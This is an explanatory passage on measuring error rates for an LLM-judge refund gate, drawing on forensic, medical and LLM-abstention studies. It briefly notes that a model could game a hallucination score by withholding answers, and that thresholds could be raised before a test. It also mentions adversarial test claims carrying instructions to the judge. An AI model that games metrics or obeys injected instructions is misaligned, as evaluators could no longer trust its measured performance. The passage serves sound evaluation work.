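The last two columns apply the same formulas separately to the 1,000 invalid claims and the 9,000 valid ones. For example, the gate decided 500 of the invalid claims and accepted 60 of them, or 12%. (By coincidence, 12% is also the share of rejected claims that are valid.) The gate behaved identically in every row, yet the highest rate for all claims is almost 18 times the lowest.

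Each treatment implies an error rate for the reviewers. If they are wrong on a share e of the escalated claims, the whole-process error rate is (120 + 2,000 × e) / 10,000. Counting abstentions as correct implies e = 0, counting them as wrong implies e = 100%, and counting each as half an error implies e = 50%, the rate expected if reviewers tossed a coin. Leaving abstentions out implies e = 1.5%, which would require reviewers to be as accurate on the difficult claims as the gate is on the easy ones. With the 10% assumed earlier for reviewers, the whole-process rate is 3.2%, which none of the four treatments gives.

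### Inconclusive answers in forensic science

Forensic scientists have long disagreed about how to count abstentions. An examiner who compares two fingerprints or two bullets normally answers "identification" (same source), "exclusion" (different sources) or "inconclusive". In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court listed error rates among the factors that judges can consider before admitting scientific evidence. Researchers estimate these rates by testing examiners on pairs of known origin.

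*A Variance Decomposition Approach to Inconclusives in Forensic Black Box Studies* (Luby and Kadane, 2025) recalculates the results of two such studies, one with 169 fingerprint examiners and one with 173 firearms examiners.

| Pairs compared | Inconclusives left out | Counted as correct | Counted as wrong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fingerprints, different sources | 0.2% | 0.1% | 21% |
| Fingerprints, same source | 14.2% | 7.5% | 55% |
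| Bullets, different sources | 1.8% | 0.8% | 58% |
| Bullets, same source | 4.6% | 3.6% | 25% |

An error is a false identification on pairs from different sources and a false exclusion on pairs from the same source. Both original studies counted inconclusives as correct, which gives the lowest rate in every row. For fingerprints from different sources, the error rate from the same answers is either 0.1% or 21%, depending on how inconclusives are counted.

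The bullet figures cover only examiners who made at least one exclusion based on fine marks. The others made none, possibly because some laboratories forbid such exclusions unless the examiner has access to the gun. When these other examiners compared bullets from different guns, they gave very few firm answers, all of which were false identifications. Their error rate was therefore 0.4% with inconclusives counted as correct and 100% with them left out.

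The argument for leaving inconclusives out is that they make no claim that could be false. Swofford, Lund and colleagues (2024), in *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science*, attribute this view to Arkes and Koehler, who regard an inconclusive as a statement that the evidence is insufficient. In 2016, the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology also suggested leaving inconclusives out. But the rate then covers only the easier cases. As *How to make better forensic decisions* explains, the inconclusive option creates two thresholds, and examiners decline to answer the cases between them. The retailer's gate works the same way, so its 1.5% is little evidence of how the judge would do on the 2,000 claims in the middle.

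Counting inconclusives as correct keeps every comparison in the denominator, so the error rate is the share of all comparisons that ended in a false statement. That figure is meaningful, but it is easy to lower by answering "inconclusive" more often. Swofford and colleagues imagine one method that always answers "inconclusive" and another that answers every comparison correctly. Both have false positive and false negative rates of 0%.

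Forensic examiners may answer "inconclusive" more often when they know they are being tested. Undark's *Rifling Through the Evidence* (2026) cites a survey in which firearms examiners called about 20% of routine cases inconclusive, compared with more than 50% in some studies. The Houston Forensic Science Center slips test samples into ordinary casework, and examiners sometimes spot them. In a 2025 analysis by Scurich and colleagues, examiners who had spotted a test were 43.5% more likely to answer "inconclusive". The evidence is thin, because only three of 11 examiners spotted the samples. Other researchers dispute the finding, and the journal is investigating concerns about the paper.

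A gate applies the same rule in a test as in ordinary work, unless the person who sets its thresholds changes them for the test. A retailer that counts abstentions as correct could raise both thresholds just before a test and get a lower error rate from the same judge.

The argument for counting inconclusives as wrong is that an examiner who can't answer has failed the task. Cuellar, a statistician quoted by Undark, compares such an examiner to a student who writes "inconclusive" in an exam. According to a summary by CSAFE, a US research centre for forensic statistics, counting inconclusives as correct is useful for rating individual examiners, while counting them as wrong reflects the performance of the process. This distinction makes sense because it would be unfair to blame an examiner for a badly damaged bullet, but investigators who needed an answer still didn't get one. But "inconclusive"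 may be the only honest answer for that bullet, and a rule that penalises it as heavily as a false identification encourages guessing.

Half credit counts each abstention as half an error, a compromise between the two extremes. For bullets from different guns, it gives the first group of examiners an error rate of about 30%. That figure is a midpoint rather than an estimate, because nobody has shown that an unanswered comparison does half as much harm as a false identification.

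How tentative answers are counted can affect an error rate more than how abstentions are counted. In a handwriting study, examiners made 3,713 decisions about samples by different writers, and in 114 of them they definitely attributed the samples to the same writer, an error rate of 3.1%. Kukucka (2022), in *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates*, objected that this counted inconclusives as correct, and left them out to get 114 / 3,166, or 3.6%. Adding the 147 times when examiners wrongly answered "probably" the same writer raised the rate to 8.2%. Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Kukucka*, answered that they count inconclusives as neither errors nor correct decisions, and that they had already published the 3.6% among other rates. Only 15% of the answers were inconclusive, so leaving them out changed the rate much less than adding the wrong "probably"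 answers did.

### Dividing inconclusives between examiner and item

Luby and Kadane propose a different approach, which is to work out how many inconclusives are due to the examiners and how many to the items. They illustrate it with eight examiners who each compare the same four items and answer "inconclusive" a quarter of the time overall. If two examiners always answer "inconclusive" and the other six never do, the examiners explain the result. If all eight answer "inconclusive" on the same item and on no other, the item explains it. The formula is:

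examiners' share = examiner variance / (examiner variance + item variance)

Examiner variance measures how much the rate of inconclusive answers differs between examiners, and item variance how much it differs between items. The examiners' share is 1 in the example with two very cautious examiners and 0 in the example with one difficult item. Luby and Kadane then count that share of the inconclusives as failures:

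failure rate = (errors + examiners' share × inconclusives) / all comparisons

In the real studies, examiners saw different sets of items, so an examiner with many inconclusives may simply have had harder ones. Luby and Kadane correct for this with a model from educational testing. The probability that examiner i reaches a conclusion on item j is:

1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ + ζⱼ))

Here θ is the examiner's tendency to reach a conclusion and ζ is the item's tendency to allow one. The variances of θ and ζ replace the raw variances in the formula for the examiners' share.

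| Pairs compared | Examiners' share of inconclusives | Failure rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fingerprints, different sources | 20% | 4.2% |
| Fingerprints, same source | 7% | 10.6% |
| Bullets, different sources | 87% | 50.7% |
| Bullets, same source | 37% | 11.6% |

Fingerprint examiners mostly agreed on which pairs were too difficult. On bullets from different guns, whether the answer was "inconclusive" depended far more on who was looking. (The bullet rows again exclude examiners who never made an exclusion based on fine marks.)

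The method gives unstable results for the excluded group, bullets from different guns. The examiners' share was 25% with the raw variances and 99.5% with the model, so the failure rate is either 26% or 99.5%. The method also can't detect caution that all examiners share. If all eight examiners in the example had refused to answer an easy item, the formula would still have attributed the refusals to the item. If they had answered "inconclusive" every time, both variances would be zero and the share would be undefined (0/0).

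Biedermann's more basic objection, in *‘Inconclusives’*, is that an inconclusive is an answer an examiner gives, not a property of the item, and it makes no claim that could be compared with the truth. If no single inconclusive can be an error, it is unclear how a fraction of them can be "potential errors". Luby and Kadane avoid the word "error" in the name of their rate, but Biedermann asks how users should handle the difference between a failure rate and an error rate.

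Even so, Biedermann welcomes the study of where inconclusives occur, which would also help the retailer. Suppose a second judge assesses the 2,000 escalated claims. If it also abstains on nearly all of them, the claims probably contain too little evidence, and the retailer should ask customers for more. If it decides most of them correctly, the first judge is poorly suited to those claims. The retailer can use this comparison to guide improvements without changing the published error rate.

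### How medicine counts unclear results

Medical researchers face the same choice when a test result is neither positive nor negative. *Diagnostic accuracy studies* (Shinkins, Thompson and colleagues, 2013) separates invalid results, such as one from a contaminated sample, from valid results that fall between positive and negative. Repeating the test may fix an invalid result, but a valid but unclear result should normally stay the same. In a refund gate, unreadable output from the judge is an invalid result, and a middling confidence score is a valid but unclear one.

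For valid results, Shinkins and colleagues recommend a 3×2 table, with rows for positive, inconclusive and negative results and columns for patients with and without the disease. Researchers should report invalid results separately, with their causes. Reviews covering 1,156 studies of medical tests found that only 35% adequately reported whether there were inconclusive results.

A study of CT scans for bladder cancer shows how much the treatment matters. About 15% of the scans were valid but inconclusive.

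| | Inconclusives left out | Counted as positive |
|---|---:|---:|
| Patients with cancer who test positive | 94% | 95% |
| Patients without cancer who test negative | 100% | 83% |
| Positive results that are correct | 99% | 58% |
| Negative results that are correct | 98% | 98% |

The researchers wanted to know whether the scan could replace a flexible cystoscopy, an examination of the bladder with a camera. For this purpose, Shinkins and colleagues count inconclusive scans as positive because patients with either result would go on to a further, more invasive examination. Their principle is to group unclear results by what happens to the patient next, which is less arbitrary than any of the four general treatments.

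A stricter rule, "intention to diagnose", counts every unclear result as wrong. An unreadable scan is a false negative if the patient has the disease and a false positive if not. *A trivariate meta-analysis of diagnostic studies accounting for prevalence and non-evaluable subjects* (Ma, Suri and Chu, 2014) compares several ways of handling unreadable scans in 26 studies of CT scans of the heart's arteries. When unreadable scans were left out, CT detected 98.0% of diseased patients and cleared 87.4% of healthy ones. Under intention to diagnose, the figures were 91.7% and 76.2%.

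Ma and colleagues argue that the strict rule understates how good a test is. If scans fail at random within the diseased group and within the healthy group, the readable scans are a fair sample of each group, so leaving out the unreadable ones gives the right answer on average. In simulations built on this assumption, the strict rule underestimated both detection and clearance by about 12% when a tenth of the results were missing.

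The argument's logic is sound, but its assumption that the decided claims are a fair sample fails for a gate that abstains when confidence is low. If the score is at all informative, the invalid claims that the gate decides are easier than those it escalates. The assumption would be reasonable for claims that the gate escalated because the judge was offline for an hour.

In medicine, STARD, a reporting standard for studies of medical tests, also covers the disclosure of indeterminate results. EQUATOR Network's *Indeterminate results* asks researchers to state how they handled such results and encourages them to give the number and the reasons. It calls counting them all as wrong the "worst-case scenario" and counting them all as correct the "best-case scenario". According to Luby and Kadane, 2007 guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration in effect uses these two cases as upper and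 lower bounds on the error rate. For the retailer, the bounds would be 21.2% and 1.2%. They hold however good the reviewers are, but they are too far apart to be very useful.

A fall in accuracy may not affect the decision that matters. Gallo, Campanile and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Coronary CT Angiography*, compared CT scans with invasive examinations in 95 patients who were due to have a heart valve replaced. Of 285 blood vessels, 78 were unreadable on the scan. Accuracy was 87% without these vessels and 66% with them. The researchers got the 66% by counting unreadable vessels as blocked, which was correct for a few of them. Counting all 78 as wrong would have given about 63%.

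"Clear" results were still correct 95% of the time, because no unreadable vessel counted as clear. Doctors can therefore rely on a clear scan as much as before when deciding which patients can avoid the invasive examination, although fewer patients will get a clear scan. Similarly, 0.8% of the retailer's automatic refunds go to invalid claims, whatever it decides about the claims it escalates.

### The hidden value of an abstention

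Researchers who test language models often use a single score to summarise a system that can abstain. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares two hypothetical models. One answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and the other answers 80% and gets 90% of those right.

| | Answers 5% | Answers 80% |
|---|---:|---:|
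| Accuracy (right answers / all questions) | 4.95% | 72% |
| Hallucination rate (wrong answers / all questions) | 0.05% | 8% |
| Accuracy minus hallucination rate | 4.9% | 64% |

The model that answers more has the better accuracy and the worse hallucination rate. As Zhang and colleagues point out, each score implicitly assigns a value to abstention. Accuracy counts it as a wrong answer, the hallucination rate counts it as a right one, and the difference between the two scores places it halfway. The forensic dispute included these same three treatments under other names. A model could improve its hallucination rate by withholding answers at random.

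Chow's rule for when to abstain shows what each score rewards. Accuracy penalizes an abstention as much as an error, so abstaining never helps. The hallucination rate doesn't penalize abstentions at all, so abstaining on everything gives a perfect score. The halfway score penalizes an abstention half as much as an error. As shown earlier, abstaining never helps under that penalty if there are only two possible verdicts, but it can help on open questions, where even the model's best answer may be wrong more than half the time. The retailer's own prices for errors and reviews don't match any of these penalties. If it wants a single score, the total monthly cost of errors and reviews is a better choice, because the prices are explicit.

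To compare two systems fairly, Zhang and colleagues adjust one until both answer the same share of questions, then compare their error rates. They compared a model that had been trained to abstain using TruthRL with an untrained version of the same model, whose least certain answers they withheld. When they used the untrained model's best confidence signal, about 84% of the answers withheld under either method would have been wrong, across nine combinations of model and dataset. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from answering more questions correctly, but in a single score it would have looked like better judgement about when to abstain.

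### Risk–coverage curves

A risk–coverage curve shows the error rate at every possible coverage. To draw one, the retailer would sort the judge's verdicts from most to least confident. It would then let the gate decide only the first, then the first two, and so on, plotting the selective error rate at each step. The curve normally rises with coverage. A judge whose curve is lower than another's at every coverage is the better choice.

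Two curves often cross, so researchers usually compare the area under the curve, or AURC, which is the average error rate over all levels of coverage. If r(c) is the selective error rate at coverage c, then:

AURC = ∫₀¹ r(c) dc

*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) shows that this average gives too much weight to errors made with high confidence. The paper proposes dividing the errors by all cases instead of only the decided ones, and calls the result the generalized risk. For the retailer, this is the 1.2% from counting abstentions as correct. The area under the generalized risk coverage curve (AUGRC) is the average chance that a case ends in an undetected error.

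The table illustrates the difference with ten claims and one wrong verdict. It approximates each area by averaging the rate over the ten possible levels of coverage.

| Position of the wrong verdict | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---:|---:|
| Most confident | 29.3% | 10% |
| Second | 19.3% | 9% |
| Ninth | 2.1% | 2% |
| Least confident | 1.0% | 1% |

Moving the error down one place lowers the AUGRC by one point wherever the error starts. It lowers the AURC by ten points at the top of the list but only about one at the bottom, so the AURC can get worse when the ranking gets better. Suppose two of the ten verdicts are wrong. If the errors are first and tenth, a randomly chosen right verdict ranks above a randomly chosen wrong one 50% of the time, compared with 38% if they are fourth and fifth. Lower is better for both measures. The AUGRC is lower for the first order (11% against 13%), but the AURC is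 lower for the second (19.4% against 30.3%).

Traub and colleagues tested 13 ways of computing confidence on six datasets, and the new measure substantially changed the rankings on five of them. Penalising confident errors heavily has some merit, because no threshold will remove an error at the very top of the confidence list unless it escalates everything. But a single wrong reference label near the top could determine which judge has the better AURC.

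The retailer can use either area to choose between judges before it has set any thresholds. It should not report either one as the error rate of a working gate, because both average over levels of coverage that the gate never uses.

### Reporting the table before the rate

The Texas Forensic Science Commission, which accredits the state's crime laboratories, chose tables over any of the competing error rates. Its 2024 *Final Report on Complaint* recommends that firearms examiners present one table showing how often their laboratory's method leads to each answer on same-source and different-source pairs, and a second showing how often examiners agree with one another. The recommendation follows Swofford and colleagues, who point out that two error rates are not enough to reconstruct the six cells of the first table.

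The retailer should likewise begin with its table of accepted, escalated and rejected claims, divided into valid and invalid, so that readers who prefer to count abstentions differently can calculate their own error rate. The table also shows that the gate escalates 50% of invalid claims but only 17% of valid ones, so a claim that reaches a reviewer has a 25% chance of being invalid, compared with 10% for claims in general.

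Any summary should come after the table and include its denominator. For the automatic stage, the retailer could write that 120 of the 8,000 claims decided by the gate alone were wrong (1.5%), and that it escalated 2,000 of 10,000 claims (20%). Leaving abstentions out is acceptable here because the second figure reveals how many there were. (The full public report needs more than this.)

To calculate the error rate of the whole process, the retailer doesn't need a special rule for claims that a person goes on to decide, because each ends in a decision that is either right or wrong. A forensic examiner's "inconclusive" may instead be the final finding on a bullet, and a chatbot that declines a question may leave the user with no answer. Counting all 2,000 escalated refund claims as wrong would give ten times as many mistakes as the 200 the retailer's reviewers are assumed to make, while counting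 them all as correct would leave out those 200.

Claims that nobody ever decides still need a counting rule. Suppose 100 of the 2,000 lapse because the customers never send a photograph the reviewer asked for. If reviewers are wrong on 10% of the other 1,900, the process makes 120 + 190 = 310 known mistakes. Its error rate is then between 3.1% and 4.1%, depending on how many of the 100 count as mistakes.

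The retailer can narrow this down by applying the medical principle and asking what happens to the claim next. A customer whose claim lapses gets no refund, so the claim should count as rejected. If 75 of the 100 claims were valid, counting them this way adds 75 false rejections, and the whole-process error rate is 3.85%.

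## Building a test suite for the whole gate

Every error rate so far depends on knowing which claims were valid. The retailer can afford to find this out only for a sample, so it needs a test suite, a set of labelled claims used only to measure the finished gate. The test has to cover the whole process because the judge's accuracy is a poor guide to how many customers get a wrong decision.

In the month of 10,000 claims, 120 automatic decisions were wrong. If the judge was also wrong on a quarter of the 2,000 escalated claims, it was wrong on 620 claims in total, or 6.2%. The process as a whole was wrong on only 3.2%, because reviewers corrected many of the judge's mistakes. Now suppose the retailer buys a new judge that is wrong on 500 claims but makes half of its mistakes with high confidence. The gate makes 250 wrong automatic decisions, and reviewers who still get 10% of 2,000 escalated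 claims wrong add another 200. The judge's error rate has fallen from 6.2% to 5.0%, but the error rate of the whole process has risen from 3.2% to 4.5%.

Each of the other stages can go wrong in ways that a test of the judge alone would miss:

| Stage | Example of a fault |
|---|---|
| Intake | The web form drops the customer's photograph |
| Parsing | The software reads a broken output as "valid" |
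| Hard rules | A rule blocks claims it was never meant to cover |
| Thresholds | A new version of the judge gives lower scores, and escalations double |
| Escalation | Claims wait in the queue until they lapse |
| Review | Reviewers confirm the judge's wrong verdicts |
| Payment | The software pays a claim that the reviewer refused |

### Running a claim through the whole process

The retailer can test all of these stages at once by treating each test case as a real claim:

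1. Fix the versions of the judge, its instructions, the rule, the thresholds and the reviewers' guidance, and record them.
2. Store the reference label where neither the software nor the reviewers can see it.
3. Submit the claim through the form that customers use, with its attachments and with the order record as it stood on the day of the claim.
4. Let the judge, the parser and the rule run as usual, and log what each of them produces.
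5. If the gate escalates the claim, put it in the ordinary queue without any mark, so that a reviewer handles it at the ordinary pace.
6. Record the decision the customer would have received, and stop only the payment itself.
7. Compare that decision with the reference label. Keep claims that crashed, timed out or lapsed in the total.

The last step compares only final decisions, but the log shows where each mistake began. If the retailer pays an invalid claim, staff can see whether the judge misread the message, the parser misread the judge's output or a reviewer overruled a correct verdict.

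Real claims have already been through steps 3 to 6, with reviewers who had no reason to behave unusually, so the retailer only has to add reference labels to a sample of them. It needs the full procedure for claims that its staff invent, and for testing a new version of the gate before launch. For that test, it can resubmit old claims as long as they go to reviewers who haven't seen them before.

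### Four suites for four purposes

Test claims can come from several places, and their origin determines what the results mean.

| Suite | Where the claims come from | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | Live claims, chosen by chance | The error rate in live use |
| Hard or rare cases | Staff look for them on purpose | Comparing versions of the gate on that kind of claim |
| Misleading cases | Staff write them to fool the gate | Whether a particular trick works |
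| Regression cases | Past failures | Whether an old fault has come back |

A statement such as "3.2% of our decisions are wrong" has to be based on the random sample, because only that sample contains each kind of claim about as often as it occurs in live use. The software should choose the sample by random number as claims arrive, before anybody knows how the gate will treat them. Complaints can't replace the sample, because a customer whose valid claim is refused may complain, but a customer who gets an undeserved refund won't.

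The other suites are still useful. Concert tickets might make up only 3 in 1,000 random claims, too few to measure the gate's error rate on them, so the retailer would have to collect ticket claims deliberately. A suite of misleading claims might include forged receipts, polished false stories and messages containing instructions to the judge. If the gate pays 30 out of 100 of these, the retailer has a problem to fix, but it still doesn't know how often real customers submit such claims.

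A pooled error rate for the four suites depends on how many cases each suite contains, so it doesn't measure how often the gate is wrong in practice. If the gate makes 32 mistakes in 1,000 random claims, 40 in 200 hard ones, 30 in 100 misleading ones and 2 in 100 regression cases, the pooled rate is 104 / 1,400, or 7.4%. If staff then add 600 regression cases and the gate gets them all right, the pooled rate falls to 5.2%, although neither the gate nor the customers have changed.

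A 2023 proficiency test for firearms examiners, described in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (Scurich and Albright, 2026), shows the same effect in people. The test gave about 280 examiners one bullet from a known gun and asked which of four other bullets came from that gun. None did. Three came from a second gun, and examiners wrongly declared a match for these in 161 of 840 answers, or 19.2%. The fourth came from a visibly different type of gun, and only one examiner called it a match. Including that easy bullet lowers the error rate to 162 / 1,119, or 14.5%, and a few more easy bullets would have brought it below 10%. Error rates on firearms tests from the company that runs this one are usually 1% or less, and its president has acknowledged commercial pressure to make tests easier.

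Medical researchers have measured how much the choice of cases matters. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (Pavlou, Kurtz and Song, 2021) cites a review of 184 studies of medical tests. Studies that recruited known patients and healthy people separately overstated the diagnostic odds ratio, which combines sensitivity and specificity, about threefold compared with studies that recruited everybody from one population. The paper also compares studies of ultrasound for blood clots in the leg. The scan detected 70% of clots in a study that enrolled every eligible patient in turn, but all of them in studies that did not, possibly because the researchers had left out difficult patients. A retailer whose test suite consists of clear frauds and obviously honest customers should expect similarly inflated results.

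### Mistakes that nobody looks for

The easiest labels to get come from claims that somebody has already investigated, which are mostly the escalated ones. Using only these labels creates verification bias, the distortion that arises when a test's result influences which cases people check.

Suppose the retailer fully investigates every claim that its gate escalated or rejected, but none that the gate accepted. The investigators find 940 invalid claims, 50 of which reviewers had paid, so the process seems to let through 5.3% of invalid claims. The true figure is 11%, because the gate accepted another 60 invalid claims that nobody investigated.

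The distortion can be much larger. Doctors use a heart scan called SPECT to look for coronary artery disease and an invasive examination, angiography, to confirm it. Patients with a normal scan are less likely to have angiography, so researchers rarely discover the cases the scan missed. In one study that Pavlou and colleagues cite, the scan appeared to detect 98% of patients with the disease and to clear 13% of those without it. After a statistical correction for who had been examined, the figures were 65% and 67%. Such corrections assume that patients who had angiography resemble those with the same scan result who did not, which is hard to check afterwards. Choosing some cases for examination at random avoids that assumption.

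The same problem appears with language models in *Curating Merchant-Matching Training Data with Two Confidence-Gated Local LLM Judges* (Huang, Pei and Wang, 2026). Card payments arrive with cryptic merchant names, and a judge has to pick the right merchant from about 20 candidates or answer that none fits. The researchers ran two judges on 2,000 payments that experts had labelled. The gate accepted an answer only if both judges agreed, and sent the other payments to review.

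| Result of the gate | Payments | Wrong according to the experts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Accepted, both judges chose the same merchant | 938 | 5 |
| Accepted, both judges found no match | 695 | 46 |
| Sent to review | 367 | – |

Overall, 96.9% of the gate's accepted answers were correct. But 46 of the 51 mistakes were false "no match" answers, and none of those 46 was in the review queue. Staff who checked only the 367 payments on which the judges disagreed would have found that at least one judge was right on 358 of them, and might have concluded that the judges rarely failed together.

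Changing the confidence threshold would not have helped, because the 46 mistakes remained even when the researchers removed it. Two further models left 24 of them unresolved. Huang and colleagues conclude that an audit has to sample accepted answers, particularly the "no match" ones. With 46 mistakes among 695 answers, even a random sample of 50 would include at least one mistake about 97% of the time.

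The retailer should therefore audit its automatic decisions every month, drawing separate random samples from the accepted and rejected claims. Few claims are rejected, but in the example 12% of those rejections are wrong, so auditing 100 rejections would reveal about 12 mistakes. Auditing 300 accepted claims would reveal only two or three.

Lawyers do something similar when they use software to find documents for a court case. Normally nobody reads the documents that the software classifies as irrelevant, so lawyers check a random sample of them for missed documents. This is called an elusion test. Suppose the software discards 900,000 of a million documents, and lawyers read the other 100,000 and confirm that 21,000 are relevant. If 15 of 1,500 sampled discards turn out to be relevant, the elusion rate is only 1%, but 1% of 900,000 is 9,000 missed documents. The search therefore found about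 21,000 of 30,000 relevant documents, or 70%.

The retailer has to make the same conversion, and its small audit makes the result imprecise. Two invalid claims in a sample of 300 suggest about 50 among the 7,500 accepted claims, but the upper confidence bound of 2.1% allows for 156. The other two piles contain 940 invalid claims, so the retailer would be paying 5% of all invalid claims if it accepted 50 and 14% if it accepted 156.

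### Who decides what was right

A reference label should rest on better evidence than the gate had. For a refund claim, experienced staff could trace the parcel, inspect the returned coat and call the customer. They should follow written criteria and should not belong to the team responsible for the gate's results.

They also shouldn't know what the gate decided. Pavlou and colleagues warn that people who know a test was positive may search harder for the disease, and that accuracy is overstated if the test's result helps determine the diagnosis. Both could happen to a retailer whose investigators start from the judge's summary of a claim. Mixing accepted, rejected and escalated claims together hides the gate's decision without any extra work.

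Scurich and Albright cite the only study of this effect in firearms examination. The odds that a second examiner disagreed with the first were five times higher when the second didn't know the first's conclusion. The study used real cases in which nobody knew the true answer, so it can't show that the blind checks were more accurate. But it suggests that a second opinion from somebody who has seen the first is worth much less than it appears.

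At least two people should label each claim separately, with a third to settle disagreements. The retailer should keep the original labels, because the share of claims on which its experts disagree indicates how precise the error rate can be. It should also be wary of treating the most common answer as the truth. In the 2023 bullet test, the organisers knew that none of the bullets matched, but they also scored "inconclusive" as correct because it was the most common answer. A score based on consensus measures agreement with colleagues, and it penalises anyone who notices something the others missed.

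Some claims will still have no clear answer after a full investigation. Pavlou and colleagues describe a study of scans for appendicitis in which 63 of 589 patients had no confirmed diagnosis. The researchers calculated accuracy twice, once as if all 63 had appendicitis and once as if none did. The retailer can do the same. If 20 of 1,000 sampled claims have no clear answer and 30 of the others were wrongly decided, the error rate is between 3.0% and 5.0%.

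### Correcting for an imperfect labeller

Full investigations are expensive, so the retailer might have staff do a quicker check and mark each final decision as right or wrong. Some of these labels will be incorrect, and if wrong decisions are rare, right decisions marked as wrong can outnumber them.

Rogan and Gladen published a correction for this in 1978, for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Let R be the true error rate, q the share of decisions that the labeller marks as wrong, s the share of wrong decisions that the labeller catches, and f the share of right decisions that the labeller marks as wrong by mistake. Then:

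q = s × R + f × (1 − R)

Solving for R gives:

R = (q − f) / (s − f)

Suppose the labeller catches 90% of wrong decisions and mistakenly marks 2% of right ones, and marks 48 of 1,000 sampled decisions as wrong. The uncorrected error rate is 4.8%. The corrected one is:

R = (0.048 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 0.028 / 0.88 = 3.2%

The formula is only as good as the values of s and f, which the retailer has to estimate by fully investigating some of the same decisions. The value of f matters most:

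| Right decisions marked as wrong (f) | Corrected error rate if s = 90% |
|---:|---:|
| 0.5% | 4.8% |
| 1% | 4.3% |
| 2% | 3.2% |
| 3% | 2.1% |
| 5% | Below zero |

If the labeller marks 4 of 200 right decisions as wrong, the estimate of f is 2%, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 5%. The corrected error rate could then be anything from zero to 4.8%, so the retailer has learned very little from the quick labels. Changing s from 80% to 100% only moves the result from 3.6% to 2.9%. An organisation with a low error rate should therefore put most of its effort into measuring how often the labeller marks a right decision as wrong.

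The judge and the labeller may also make the same mistakes. For example, they may both accept a polished false claim. Pavlou and colleagues note that a test looks better than it is if it errs on the same cases as the reference standard, and worse if the errors are independent. A labeller who spots 90% of invalid claims in general might spot only half of those that got past the gate, so the retailer should measure s on decisions that the process got wrong.

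### Combining a few human labels with many model labels

Using a second language model's labels directly would be a mistake, even though it could label all 10,000 decisions for a small fraction of the cost. In the merchant study, even when two judges agreed, they were wrong on 3.1% of payments, which is about the error rate the retailer is trying to measure.

Recent methods use the model's labels only to improve an estimate that rests on human ones. The best known is prediction-powered inference, which statisticians introduced in 2023. Staff label a random sample of decisions, and the model labels both the sample and all the rest. If the model marks more decisions as wrong in the sample than it does overall, the sample probably contains more than its share of mistakes, and the estimate should come down:

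R = h + λ × (M − m)

Here h is the share of sampled decisions that staff mark as wrong, m is the share of the same sample that the model marks as wrong, and M is the share of all decisions that the model marks as wrong. λ controls how much weight the model gets.

Suppose staff check 500 decisions and find 20 mistakes (4.0%). The model marks 36 of the same 500 as wrong (7.2%), including 15 of the 20 real mistakes. Across all decisions, including those staff didn't check, it marks only 6.0% as wrong.

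| Method | Estimated error rate | Standard error, percentage points |
|---|---:|---:|
| Staff labels only (λ = 0) | 4.0% | 0.88 |
| Full weight on the model (λ = 1) | 2.8% | 1.00 |
| Best weight (λ = 0.41) | 3.5% | 0.75 |

The original method gave the model's labels full weight, which makes this estimate less precise than ignoring the model. Later versions choose the weight, λ, from the data by measuring how closely the model's labels follow the staff's. With the best weight, the 500 staff labels give an estimate as precise as about 690 would without the model. This modest gain requires a model that catches three quarters of the mistakes. A poor model can't bias the estimate much, because the staff labels are used to correct the model's errors. This holds only if staff label a random sample, and any mistakes in their labels carry over into the estimate.

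### How many claims and how many runs

The size of the random sample depends on how precise the published figure has to be. If the true rate is 3.2% and each sample happens to reflect it exactly, the results would be:

| Claims in the sample | Wrong final decisions | Upper confidence bound (95%) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 250 | 8 | 5.7% |
| 500 | 16 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 | 32 | 4.3% |
| 2,000 | 64 | 3.9% |

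Doubling the sample from 1,000 to 2,000 lowers the bound by only 0.4 points. If each full investigation takes half an hour and staff cost €30 an hour, the extra 1,000 labels cost €15,000, so most retailers would probably stop at 1,000 or fewer. They could also spread the work over several months, as long as the gate doesn't change in the meantime.

These bounds assume that the claims are independent, but invented test claims often aren't. If staff write 20 basic stories and have a model produce 50 variants of each, the suite has 1,000 claims, but a gate that fails on one variant will tend to fail on the others from the same story. The formula that converts a panel of judges into an equivalent number of independent votes works here too. With a correlation of 0.2 between variants, each story counts as 50 / (1 + 49 × 0.2), or 4.6 independent claims, and the whole suite counts as about 93.

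Repeat runs raise the same issue. If the judge sometimes changes its verdict, running the suite several times shows which claims are unstable, but it doesn't create new claims. At a correlation of 0.8 between runs, five runs of 200 claims give about as much information as 238 independent claims, rather than 1,000. A claim that goes wrong in one run out of five should count as 0.2 of a mistake. Taking the majority result would hide that mistake, even though live customers get only one run and could be affected by it. Huang and colleagues had one stored output per payment, and they acknowledge that their confidence intervals therefore leave out this variation.

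Regression cases need repeat runs the most. If an old fault now appears in only 20% of runs, the gate has a 33% chance of passing five runs in a row (0.8^5). The retailer would need 14 clean runs to bring that chance below 5%. If the fault was in the rule rather than the judge, one replay of the judge's stored output is enough, because the rule is deterministic.

The test suite must also be separate from the calibration set, since thresholds will look better on the claims used to choose them. Huang and colleagues measured this effect by choosing thresholds on half of their payments and scoring them on the other half, 400 times. Accuracy was on average only 0.14 percentage points lower on the second half. The difference was small because they were choosing only two numbers and accuracy hardly varied across the plausible range. They had also chosen the judges and instructions on the same 2,000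 payments, and splitting those payments can't measure how much that choice inflated the result.

Splitting claims at random may put related claims in both sets. If one fraud ring sends 40 similar claims, some will land in each set, and the test will overstate how well the gate would handle a new ring. The retailer should keep all claims from one customer or group in the same set. Once staff have read a failed test claim and changed the rule because of it, the retailer should move that claim to the regression cases and replace it in the test set.

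### Tests that staff don't recognise

Reviewers who know they are being tested may take more time or escalate doubtful cases to a manager. The Houston Forensic Science Center tries to avoid this by giving its mock cases the same packaging and paperwork as real ones. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) reports that staff across all the center's disciplines completed 901 such samples between 2015 and 2018 and recognised about 6% of them as tests. According to Undark, staff who spot a test get a gift card, and those who mistake a real case for a test pay the director a dollar. One examiner recognised a test because the gun's smell was too old for the supposed crime.

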